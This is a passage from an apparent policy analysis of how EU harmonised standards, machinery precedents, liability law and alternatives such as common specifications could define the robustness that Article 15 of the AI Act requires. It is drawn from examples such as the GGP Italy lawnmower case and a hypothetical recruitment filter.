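The same standard is under correction again. Work on an amendment began in September 2023, according to DIN's *EN 474-1/prA1*, and the public enquiry ran from April to June 2025. In October 2025, CECE (2025) complained that the outcome of the assessment by the Commission's consultants had prevented the working group from proceeding with the amendment, which was meant to resolve safety problems. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter checks, but the complaint points to a real problem, since a check that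 stops bad text from taking effect can also delay better text. The draft in CEN's *EN 474-1:2022/prA1* excludes autonomous mobile machinery, so it would not specify what a driverless excavator must be able to detect.

### The lawnmower that met the old standard

In April 2013, Latvia's consumer authority obtained samples of an electric lawnmower made by GGP Italy as part of a joint inspection campaign. A Slovenian laboratory measured 87 mm between the edge of the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 edition of the relevant standard required at least 120 mm, but the maker had used the 2006 edition, which gave no figure. The law required only an adequate distance.

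The distributor withdrew the mower under pressure from Latvia, and in June 2015 the Commission declared the Latvian measure justified. GGP Italy sued, and the General Court annulled the Commission's decision in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017). The Commission had cited the new edition of the standard in April 2011 without setting a date for the old one to lose its effect. A note in the Official Journal referred readers to the standards body's withdrawal date, 1 September 2013. Until then, a mower built to either edition had a presumption of conformity.

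The authorities could still have acted against the mower, but they had to prove that it breached the legal requirement, and they had proved only that it did not meet the newer standard. In December 2018 the Commission reversed its position and found the Latvian measure unjustified (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892*).

Neither the Court nor the Commission found that 87 mm was safe. More than five and a half years after Latvia obtained the samples, the dispute had settled which edition of the standard applied, but not whether a foot could reach the blade. By then, GGP Italy had not made the mower for five years.

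Makers need the overlap between editions to redesign products and sell their stock. The General Court noted that the Commission can set a different end date if it publishes that date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) kept most replaced standards in effect for about 18 months. If the robustness standard follows this pattern, then for about 18 months after a new edition appears, a provider could still sell a recruitment filter tested against the previous edition's attacks. An authority that objected would have to prove that the filter was not robust enough under Article 15, which sets no numerical threshold.

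### How often does the EU correct standards?

Restrictions give a rough count of known faults. The Commission's machinery list had five entries with a restriction in August 2023 and 14 by March 2026, among about 800 standards. This is less than 2%, but the figure leaves out faults nobody has found and includes faults that the Commission caught before citation, such as a forestry standard that allowed a first step 700 mm high instead of 550 mm.

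Other faulty standards kept their legal effect for years. The standard for lifting devices on refuse trucks, EN 1501-5, appeared in the Official Journal in April 2022. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026) restricted it for three essential requirements. Among other things, the standard did not protect operators from getting caught in the mechanism while they cleared spilt rubbish, especially in automatic mode. Trucks built to it had had the presumption of conformity for almost four years. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, France objected to a 2013 standard for ride-on mowers because the machines can roll over, and presented accident data. The group left the matter for its next meeting.

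Ordinary revision is slower still. The same decision of March 2026 lists nine machinery standards with new editions from 2025. The median gap since the previous full edition was 13 years (range 8 to 19), or 12 if amendments are counted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) shows a gap of 14 years for industrial robots, from 2011 to 2025. Standards for woodworking machines were revised sooner, after three to seven years. Slow revision may not matter much for a standard on machine guards.

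But advances in technology can make even a machinery standard too lenient. KAN's *Earthmoving machinery* argued that mature camera systems usually give drivers a better view than mirrors, and that the standards should reflect this.

### Would anyone notice a faulty AI standard?

Even for machinery, accident data provide only weak evidence that a standard is wrong. A contractor analysing accidents with dangerous machines for the European Commission found that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail. It could not use a European database of injuries outside work because the data structures were incompatible. Participants in the Commission's expert group also stressed that a study must establish whether the machine itself was at fault. But after an accident, investigators at least have an injured person, a place and a machine to examine.

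A faulty recruitment filter leaves much less evidence. In the earlier example, a fall in accuracy of three percentage points adds 60 wrong decisions a month, but each rejected person sees only an ordinary rejection and can't compare it with the others. The employer may blame its recruiter for approving a poor shortlist, and the provider may blame the employer's settings. A weak standard would spread the same fault across many products, so comparing products might not expose it either.

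Article 73 of the AI Act creates a new source of information by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

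Reporting should work best for AI that controls physical equipment. If a robot injures someone, the provider will probably hear of it. But if a hospital alarm misses sepsis and the patient dies, doctors may attribute the death to the disease. A recruitment filter that rejects women because of their sex may trigger a report, since discrimination breaches EU law. A filter that makes random mistakes when CVs arrive as scans, which is a typical robustness failure, may harm just as many people without breaching any rule on fundamental rights, so nobody would have to report it.

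People affected by AI can also complain to a market surveillance authority, and in many cases they can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision about them. An explanation of one decision would rarely reveal a pattern of failures. Authorities would be more likely to reveal one if they grouped complaints and incident reports by type of failure and passed the results to the standards committee, but Article 73 does not require this.

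Testers can often find a weakness in an AI system before it hurts anyone, which is an advantage over machinery. They can submit thousands of altered CVs to a filter, and researchers regularly publish new attacks. The lawnmower case also began with a measurement rather than an injury, but the laboratory could compare its result with a limit of 120 mm. A tester who finds that 25% of a shortlist changes when CVs are altered has no limit to compare that figure with unless the standard sets one.

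### What a lawsuit could reveal

Victims' lawsuits can also reveal a bad standard. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

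A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A manufacturer that followed a cited harmonised standard can use the presumption of conformity to argue that there was no such breach. The court will also consider safety requirements when deciding what level of safety people were entitled to expect.

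But following the standard does not protect a manufacturer from liability, because a product can comply with safety law and still be defective. The Directive's defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements probably does not cover harmonised standards, since the manufacturer could have chosen another solution.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant knowledge is what existed when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control, which can last as long as the manufacturer supplies updates. An attack published in 2028 could therefore defeat this defence, even if the cited standard still contained only tests from 2026. New research can affect liability immediately, while the presumption of conformity continues until the Commission changes the citation.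 This gives providers a financial reason to test for more than an outdated standard requires.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For an AI system, that evidence could include robustness tests, incident logs and internal warnings about a weak threshold. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

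The standards committee may still learn little from disclosure. Courts must protect trade secrets, and companies can settle before a judgment. Member states must publish final judgments from appeal courts and supreme courts, but these may come many years after the harm. The Directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for items used professionally. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A worker injured by a robot can therefore use these powers, but someone who lost a job because of a faulty filter would have to rely on other law.

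### Can a robustness standard age more slowly?

Attacks on AI change much faster than machinery standards do, especially now that AI agents can develop attacks. Suppose someone publishes an attack in January 2028 that makes a test in the cited robustness standard worthless. If a government objected at once and the Commission moved as fast as it did on excavators, the clause would lose its presumption of conformity in November 2028. If the committee then took as long as CEN took on its first attempt to repair EN 474-1, a revised text would arrive in 2032. The Commission could act faster, since it cited the AI standard on quality management soon after that standard was adopted, but the standard had taken years to write.

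Defenders of method-based standards can reasonably reply that a clause requiring skilled testers to adapt the best published attacks to the product remains useful when a new attack appears, whereas a clause that names particular attacks can quickly become obsolete. Machinery offers some support for this, since the 2010 edition of EN ISO 12100, the general procedure for assessing risk, is still in use. But its revision has been contentious. In April 2026, France argued that the draft conflicts with the new Machinery Regulation because it would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical.

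EN ISO 12100 also has less legal weight than a standard for a specific machine. According to the European Commission's list of machinery standards, a general design standard of this kind does not, on its own, give a full presumption of conformity. A robustness standard that stays up to date by letting providers set the limits should not give one either, because it leaves out the difficult decisions.

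Committees could also put details that change quickly, such as current attacks, suitable software and recent test results, in an informative annex, which contains guidance rather than binding requirements. But changing the annex still means issuing a new edition or amendment of the standard, and the presumption of conformity applies only to the edition that the Commission has cited. A separate technical report would be easier to update. Neither the annex nor the report would give a presumption of conformity if the Commission treated them like the guidance sections of EN 18031, the radio equipment standard.

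The binding part could instead refer to a list of tests that a public laboratory updates every few months. The reference would have to mean the latest version of the list. Machinery standards often refer to a fixed edition. The draft amendment to EN 474-1, for example, needs a footnote to connect a 2013 reference with a change made in 2024. A reference to the latest version would keep the tests current, but would also let the laboratory change the requirements for a presumption of conformity without a new check by the Commission. The binding part could limit that power by allowing the laboratory to add or strengthen tests, but not to remove or weaken them.

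## Who writes the standards, and who can hold them to account?

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. The legislature left standards committees to decide what is appropriate, and they tend to leave the decision to providers. That decision includes how many failures other people should have to accept, which engineers can't determine by measuring how often a system fails. The Commission can reject a standard, but says it has no power over the technical content.

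### The choices behind a pass mark

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* identifies four choices in accuracy testing that involve values as well as technique: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of both accuracy and robustness, so robustness testing involves the same choices.

The paper's example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If two in every 1,000 users have melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would be just as accurate. Plain accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

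Suppose the provider tests such an app on 10,000 photographs taken in poor light, 20 of which show a melanoma. At one setting the app misses six cancers and flags 300 harmless moles. At a more cautious setting it misses two and flags 1,500. The second setting finds four more cancers but also raises 1,200 more false alarms, or 300 for each additional cancer found. A laboratory can measure these numbers but not whether one earlier diagnosis is worth 300 needless appointments.

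A threshold also affects who bears the errors. Suppose 900 people submit their CVs to a recruitment filter as text files and 100 submit scans, and the provider can choose between two versions of the filter.

| Version | Errors on 900 text files | Errors on 100 scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (5%) | 25 (25%) | 70 |
| B | 72 (8%) | 8 (8%) | 80 |

Version A is more accurate overall, but version B handles scanned CVs better. An employer might well prefer A, although more than a third of its errors fall on a tenth of the applicants. An applicant with a scanned CV would prefer B.

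Technical research doesn't settle such questions, because it mostly compares models with one another rather than assessing whether any of them is good enough for a particular use. The paper finds no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates or trade-offs, and expresses doubt that more specialised documents on image and language systems will supply one. ETUC describes the draft on image systems as covering how to select, apply and interpret evaluation methods, which is different from setting a pass mark.

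Machinery committees make value choices too. For some hazards that could cause serious injury, EN ISO 13849-1 accepts a safety function that fails dangerously once in 114 years of operation. Few people object, partly because the committee knew how machines injure people and included experts from accident insurers, who pay for the injuries. No insurer pays when a filter wrongly rejects an applicant, so applicants have no comparable representative with money and technical staff.

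### Who sits in JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, therefore relied on what people disclosed about themselves online, especially on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they were involved in the committee.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
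| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The method misses members who don't advertise their role. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 people missing from the study work for. The count alone therefore doesn't prove that industry had a majority, but the Commission acknowledged an industry majority in the same letter.

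A year later the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two results differ but may be compatible if consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 62% of people, including consultants, were not company employees.

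The Commission can't settle the matter from its own records. CEN and CENELEC's membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

Headcounts are also a weak measure of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, so in a committee that works by consensus, one company's view can look like agreement between countries. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, and that the expert then realised they all had the same line manager. This is one person's account, but a former staff member of the consumer organisation BEUC described something similar.

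Companies can also shape a standard by being the first to submit text. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standardisation for years, drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it and influence the draft from the start. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements, and that standards bodies' focus on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. For robustness, that preference would produce a standard that prescribes how to test but sets no limit on failure.

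### How consumer groups and trade unions take part

The 2012 standardisation Regulation provides EU funding for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The annual amounts below cover all their standardisation work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | small firms | €1.65 million | leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
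| ANEC | consumers | €1.37 million | has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | environmental groups | €833,000 | mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | trade unions | €366,000 | chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

These groups have had some influence. ANEC contributed to the quality management standard EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC listed itself, ANEC and SBS among the participants, along with non-profits such as Equinet (the network of European equality bodies) and the children's rights group 5Rights.

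Only the national standards bodies vote on a European standard, so a consumer or trade union expert can try to persuade the working group or a national delegation but cannot vote. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism of the Act's own advisory bodies, whose advice is not binding, and concludes that large corporations can dominate the process.

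The Commission acknowledges that standards also take so long to write that participation is expensive, and that these organisations lack people with the right skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a central hub to support civil society participation. Such a hub would need technical expertise to work on the robustness standard, because an objection to a threshold has little influence unless the person making it can discuss sample sizes and attack methods.

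Outsiders normally first see a draft at the public enquiry, after the committee has made most of its choices. They can then comment through their national standards body. Under CEN-CENELEC's temporary shortcut, the committee may not address their comments until the next edition.

### What the courts have decided

The EU's rule on delegating powers to outside bodies dates from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. Under the Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, because responsibility would pass to a body that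 the Treaties did not entrust with it.

The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority keep the power to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. It did so because legislation set precise conditions for using the power and courts could review how it was used.

Whether the doctrine restricts harmonised standards is contested. Critics can point out that a committee has far more discretion in deciding what counts as "appropriate" robustness than in setting the distance between a guard and a blade, which human anatomy largely determines. Defenders reply that CEN and CENELEC exercise no public power, because their standards are voluntary and have no legal effect until the Commission cites them. The point about citation is stronger than the point about voluntariness. The EU has twice postponed product requirements because standards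 were late, and the European Ombudsman observes in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance.

The Court of Justice came close to the issue in the James Elliott case of 2016, when it ruled that it could interpret a European standard because the standard formed part of EU law. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, which can make rock swell. The builder sued the supplier under Irish sales law, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such material. The Court reasoned that, although private bodies had written the standard, the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work,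 and the standard had legal effects only once the Commission had published its reference.

The Court treated harmonised standards as law, which supports demands for openness and democratic control. But its reasoning also rests on the Commission's supervision, and where that supervision is real, the Meroni objection is much weaker. The Court did not apply the Meroni doctrine, so it left open how much discretion a committee may have.

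The next ruling concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing harm to the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law overrode those interests and annulled the refusal. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

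### Side effects of the rulings

After James Elliott, the Commission revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for officials on checking standards and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. The Commission says it keeps improving its checks partly to avoid legal challenges. Industry blames this stricter review for the late citation of standards.

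The ruling on access threatens the standards bodies' income, because selling standards funds much of their work. ISO and IEC, whose texts often become European standards, went to the EU's General Court in late 2024 to contest the Commission's release of standards based on theirs. In its reply on the AI Act, the Commission interpreted the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, but argues that drafts, expert contributions and minutes have no legal effect and so are not part of EU law.

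On that reading, anyone could obtain the final robustness standard free of charge, but not the record of how the committee arrived at it. A researcher could see that the standard set a limit of 10%, or none at all, but could not find out who had proposed 5% or why the committee rejected it. The reasons matter more for such a limit than for a guard distance, because the limit reflects a value choice, which nobody can reconstruct from physical measurements such as the length of an arm.

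### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

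The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She pointed out in her letter that the standards bodies would have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and rights protection. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility difficult to reconcile with the James Elliott judgment.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that the complainant had quoted it incompletely. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work in detail and for assessing the final text. But it said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements and was developed by the proper procedure.

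The Commission says that seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. It also says that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. For AI, the Commission uses its own staff for the final assessment instead of the outside consultants who check most standards. ETUC reports that the Commission also reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and listed improvements the draft would need before citation, after which the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

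The officials use a checklist, which says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties instead of the company's competence or resources. A robustness standard that let each provider choose its own threshold would have trouble meeting the first criterion. The Commission therefore has grounds to send such a standard back, even though it says it can't set the threshold itself.

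The Commission's reply on transparency was less convincing. It rejected applying its rules for expert groups, the panels that advise it on policy, because those rules require members to have no conflict of interest. Companies that make AI would have to leave, and the committee would lose their expertise. But the European Ombudsman noted in an inquiry into expert groups that the rules also provide for publishing agendas, minutes and participants' submissions. The Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish such documents without excluding anyone. It said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the two bodies' business model.

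Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. Two days later she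 announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's claim that its review has substance. It does not settle the larger dispute over whether Parliament and Council should have left such choices to standards, because the Ombudsman examines how an institution carries out its tasks. Her suggestions are not binding, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.

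### Mandate, disclosure and expertise

Legal scholars have questioned the Act's reliance on standards since the Commission proposed it in 2021. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they had little experience of fundamental rights and the European Parliament could not veto their standards. Martin Ebers argued that standardising AI involves ethical and legal decisions that need political debate, and that legislators should not outsource them to private organisations. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argued that product safety law suits harms that engineers can specify and test, whereas protecting rights depends on context and on weighing competing interests.

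*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of in effect setting their own rules. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes keeping the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights out of standards altogether. BEUC also wants legislators to write product laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

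Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt would keep the standards but change what they contain. Under their proposal, "ethical disclosure by default", standards would prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would decide what is acceptable. The proposal responds to a dilemma. If standards bodies answer hard questions of value themselves, they lack democratic legitimacy. If they write down only what everyone already agrees on, developers are left to settle the open questions, and the standard gives a false sense of safety. *Standardised bias?* describes much the same dilemma and adds that agreement may be impossible where the science is unsettled, as it is for bias.

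For robustness, this would mean publishing the melanoma app's misses and false alarms in poor light at each setting, so that a hospital could choose a setting. A hospital has doctors who understand the trade-off, and it answers to its patients for the result. The idea works less well for the recruitment filter, because the employer would read the figures and choose, but the rejected applicants would suffer from the errors. Disclosure would help them only if the figures were public and someone, such as a trade union or an equality body, had the power to act on them.

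Defenders of the current system stress expertise, consensus and public control. An article in The European Files, written from the standards bodies' point of view, describes the process as rigorous and inclusive, with a voice for academia, industry, small firms and societal representatives. The Commission adds that companies know the technology and will have to apply the standards. It also says that JTC 21 has far more experts in law and fundamental rights than other work on product safety does.

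There is a strong case for involving industry experts in writing standards. A committee without them could easily demand tests that nobody can carry out, and a parliament is poorly placed to choose a noise level for X-ray images. But knowing how a system fails doesn't give experts a special claim to decide how many failures other people should tolerate. Consensus doesn't solve this problem either if those people have few representatives on the committee. Commission control would do more to address it if officials were willing to reject standards for lax limits as well as unclear clauses.

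### Which objections apply to robustness?

The objection about missing skills mainly concerns bias and other rights. Standards engineers rarely have the legal knowledge to decide when a difference between men and women amounts to unlawful discrimination, but they do have the technical knowledge to decide how to simulate fog or measure a system's response to a damaged file. For robustness, the committee may even have too few technical experts rather than too few legal ones, since Commission representatives told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise explained much of the delay.

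The objection about mandate applies to only part of the work on robustness. A committee can define a disturbance, a sample size or a confidence level without a democratic mandate, but it needs one, or at least clear instructions from the legislature, to decide that a medical app may miss two cancers in 20 or that a quarter of a shortlist may change when CVs arrive as scans. A standard that omits those numbers isn't neutral, because it leaves the choice to the provider, which has a stake in the result and even less of a mandate.

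Industry's influence in the committee matters for both discrimination and robustness, but it is harder to notice in robustness. Trade unions and equality bodies will recognise a weak clause on discrimination. Few people outside the companies can spot a weak clause on robustness, because it may look like a technical detail, such as averaging results over all disturbances or testing attacks with little computing power.

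Robustness and bias also overlap. In the example of the two filters, version A's error rate is five times as high for scans as for text files. If older or poorer applicants send most of the scans, this technical weakness leads to unequal treatment. The Act requires the technical documentation to state a system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used. A robustness standard could also require results for each group under each disturbance, which rights experts could then examine without having to design the test.

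## What could take over if the robustness standard is late, vague or wrong?

If the standards committee can't produce a usable robustness standard, the EU has other ways to specify what Article 15 requires. The Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself. It can also publish guidelines or add AI requirements to the law on a particular product. Standards committees can write separate standards for each sector. Regulators can ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. They can also require an authority to approve the system before it is sold.

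| Route | Who decides | Detail on robustness | Time a change takes | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | a standards committee, with a check by the Commission | tests and possibly limits | usually years | yes, once cited |
| Common specifications | the Commission, with a vote by member states | tests and limits | months at best | yes |
| Guidelines | the Commission | interpretation and examples | months | no |
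| Code of practice | outside experts, with an assessment by the Commission | commitments by the companies that sign | about nine months for the first one | no |
| Requirements in a product law | the Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | probably broad, for one group of products | two years allowed for machinery | no, but standards under that law can give one |
| Sector standard | a committee for that sector | tests and possibly limits for one use | usually years | only if the Commission cites it |
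| Safety case | the provider, then any reviewer | specific to one system | as fast as the provider revises it | no |
| Approval before sale | a public authority | specific to one type of product | depends on the authority | not needed, because the approval itself permits the sale |

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a harmonised standard and at least one of the following is true:

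- no standards body accepted the request
- the standard did not arrive by the deadline
- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standard does not comply with the request

The Commission must also not have cited a standard on the same requirement in the Official Journal, or expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The Act does not define "reasonable period".

The robustness standard missed its August 2025 deadline, which already meets one condition on the list. It is harder to argue that no standard is coming, because CEN and CENELEC opened a project for one in August 2026. That argument would be much easier to make if the draft had not reached public enquiry by spring 2027, because the standard would then almost certainly come too late for the duties that start in December.

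The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and win a vote among member states. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of the forum, so they would comment on the text that replaced their late standard.

Common specifications are better suited to a late standard than to a wrong one. Once the Commission has cited a weak robustness standard, it can't adopt specifications on the same requirement until it withdraws or restricts the citation. It could then quickly adopt specifications to fill the gap. The Machinery Directive gave it no such power, and when the excavator standard lost its presumption of conformity on visibility, manufacturers had only the law's general wording to follow for more than eight years.

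A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes the specifications harder to ignore than a voluntary standard. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

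This route partly meets the objection that private committees lack a mandate to make value choices, because the Commission answers to Parliament and governments vote on its text. But the Commission would be assessing its own work, so it could no longer serve as an outside checker. It would probably also need many of the same experts, and a shortage of technical expertise caused much of the committee's delay.

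The EU has rarely used common specifications in product law, and the main examples concern medical devices, but they can be very precise. A 2022 regulation on high-risk diagnostic tests requires makers of first-line HIV antibody tests to try them on at least 5,000 blood donors and get a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of the uninfected ones. The Commission could set such a limit because laboratories can establish who is infected, and blood services have decades of experience with the consequences of false positives and false negatives. It could set a sample size for a recruitment filter just as easily, but it would have much less evidence for choosing the pass mark.

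The Commission can miss deadlines too. It had until May 2021 to adopt common specifications for products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers. It adopted them in December 2022.

### The reform of other product laws

In May 2025 the Commission proposed a package that would extend this fallback to more product laws. Governments wanted to keep it narrow, and the Council's negotiating position treated common specifications as a last resort, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of small mid-caps*. The Council adopted that position in September 2025, and Parliament's internal market committee followed in January 2026, according to CECE's *Omnibus IV*.

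Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 June 2026. Colombo reported in *Product conformity* that the package would amend 20 laws and would allow common specifications in exceptional circumstances, where harmonised standards are unavailable or insufficient. The Commission could adopt them for only 48 months after the law enters into force. Parliament and Council still had to approve the deal formally, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital-by-default regulation in Directive and Regulation amending EU product legislation* (2026) lists the file as under deliberation.

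The time limit suggests that legislators see the power as a way to cover delays and don't want the Commission to become a permanent rival to the standards bodies. The limit would not affect Article 41 of the AI Act, which has no expiry date. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the regulations due for amendment, which include the machinery regulation but not the AI Act.

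### Guidelines and codes of practice

The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The amendments of July 2026 set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on combining the Act with other product laws, but no deadline for guidance on robustness.

Commission guidelines could be useful well before a standard exists. The Commission could explain, for example, that a provider of recruitment filters should test scanned CVs separately, or that 25% variation in a shortlist is normally too much. It could revise the guidelines whenever a new attack appeared. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and a provider that followed them would still have to prove that its filter was robust enough.

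The Commission's guidelines would carry more weight where the Commission also enforces the rules. Under the 2026 amendments, its AI Office generally has exclusive power to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. If such a company tested its recruitment filter exactly as the guidelines recommended, the AI Office would find it hard to justify a fine.

Providers can also get individual advice in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. Every member state must have one in operation, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027. At the end, the provider receives a report that authorities and notified bodies must take into account in the provider's favour. This advice helps one provider at a time and doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

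The best-known code of practice under the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind many chatbots. Independent experts drafted it in a little over nine months, between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The AI quality management standard took almost as long just to get from the end of its enquiry to citation, after years of drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, among others, while Meta refused.

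A company that signs a code of practice can rely on it to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. But according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act, so a company that doesn't sign a code has no duty to follow it.

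Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should define in advance which levels of risk they would accept and justify their choice. A faster procedure run by independent experts therefore led to much the same division of labour as the Joint Research Centre expects for robustness, in which companies follow a common method but set their own limits.

The code would not fill the gap in Article 15 in any case, because it covers models, not the high-risk systems that other companies build with them. A developer may have thoroughly tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks without checking how it ranks a scanned CV.

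### Machinery leaves most of the AI Act

The EU handles machinery differently. Since July 2026, the Machinery Regulation has been in a part of the AI Act's annex where very few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and Article 15 does not. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's own list of essential requirements. It does this through delegated acts, which are amendments it makes under a power from the legislature. Parliament or Council can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it.

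The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide protection consistent with the AI Act.

The Commission could use this opportunity to set more precise requirements. It could specify that a vision system that stops a robot when a person approaches must cope with dust, glare and partly hidden people, or hand over to a conventional device when it can't. It could instead copy Article 15 almost word for word and leave the details to a standards committee again.

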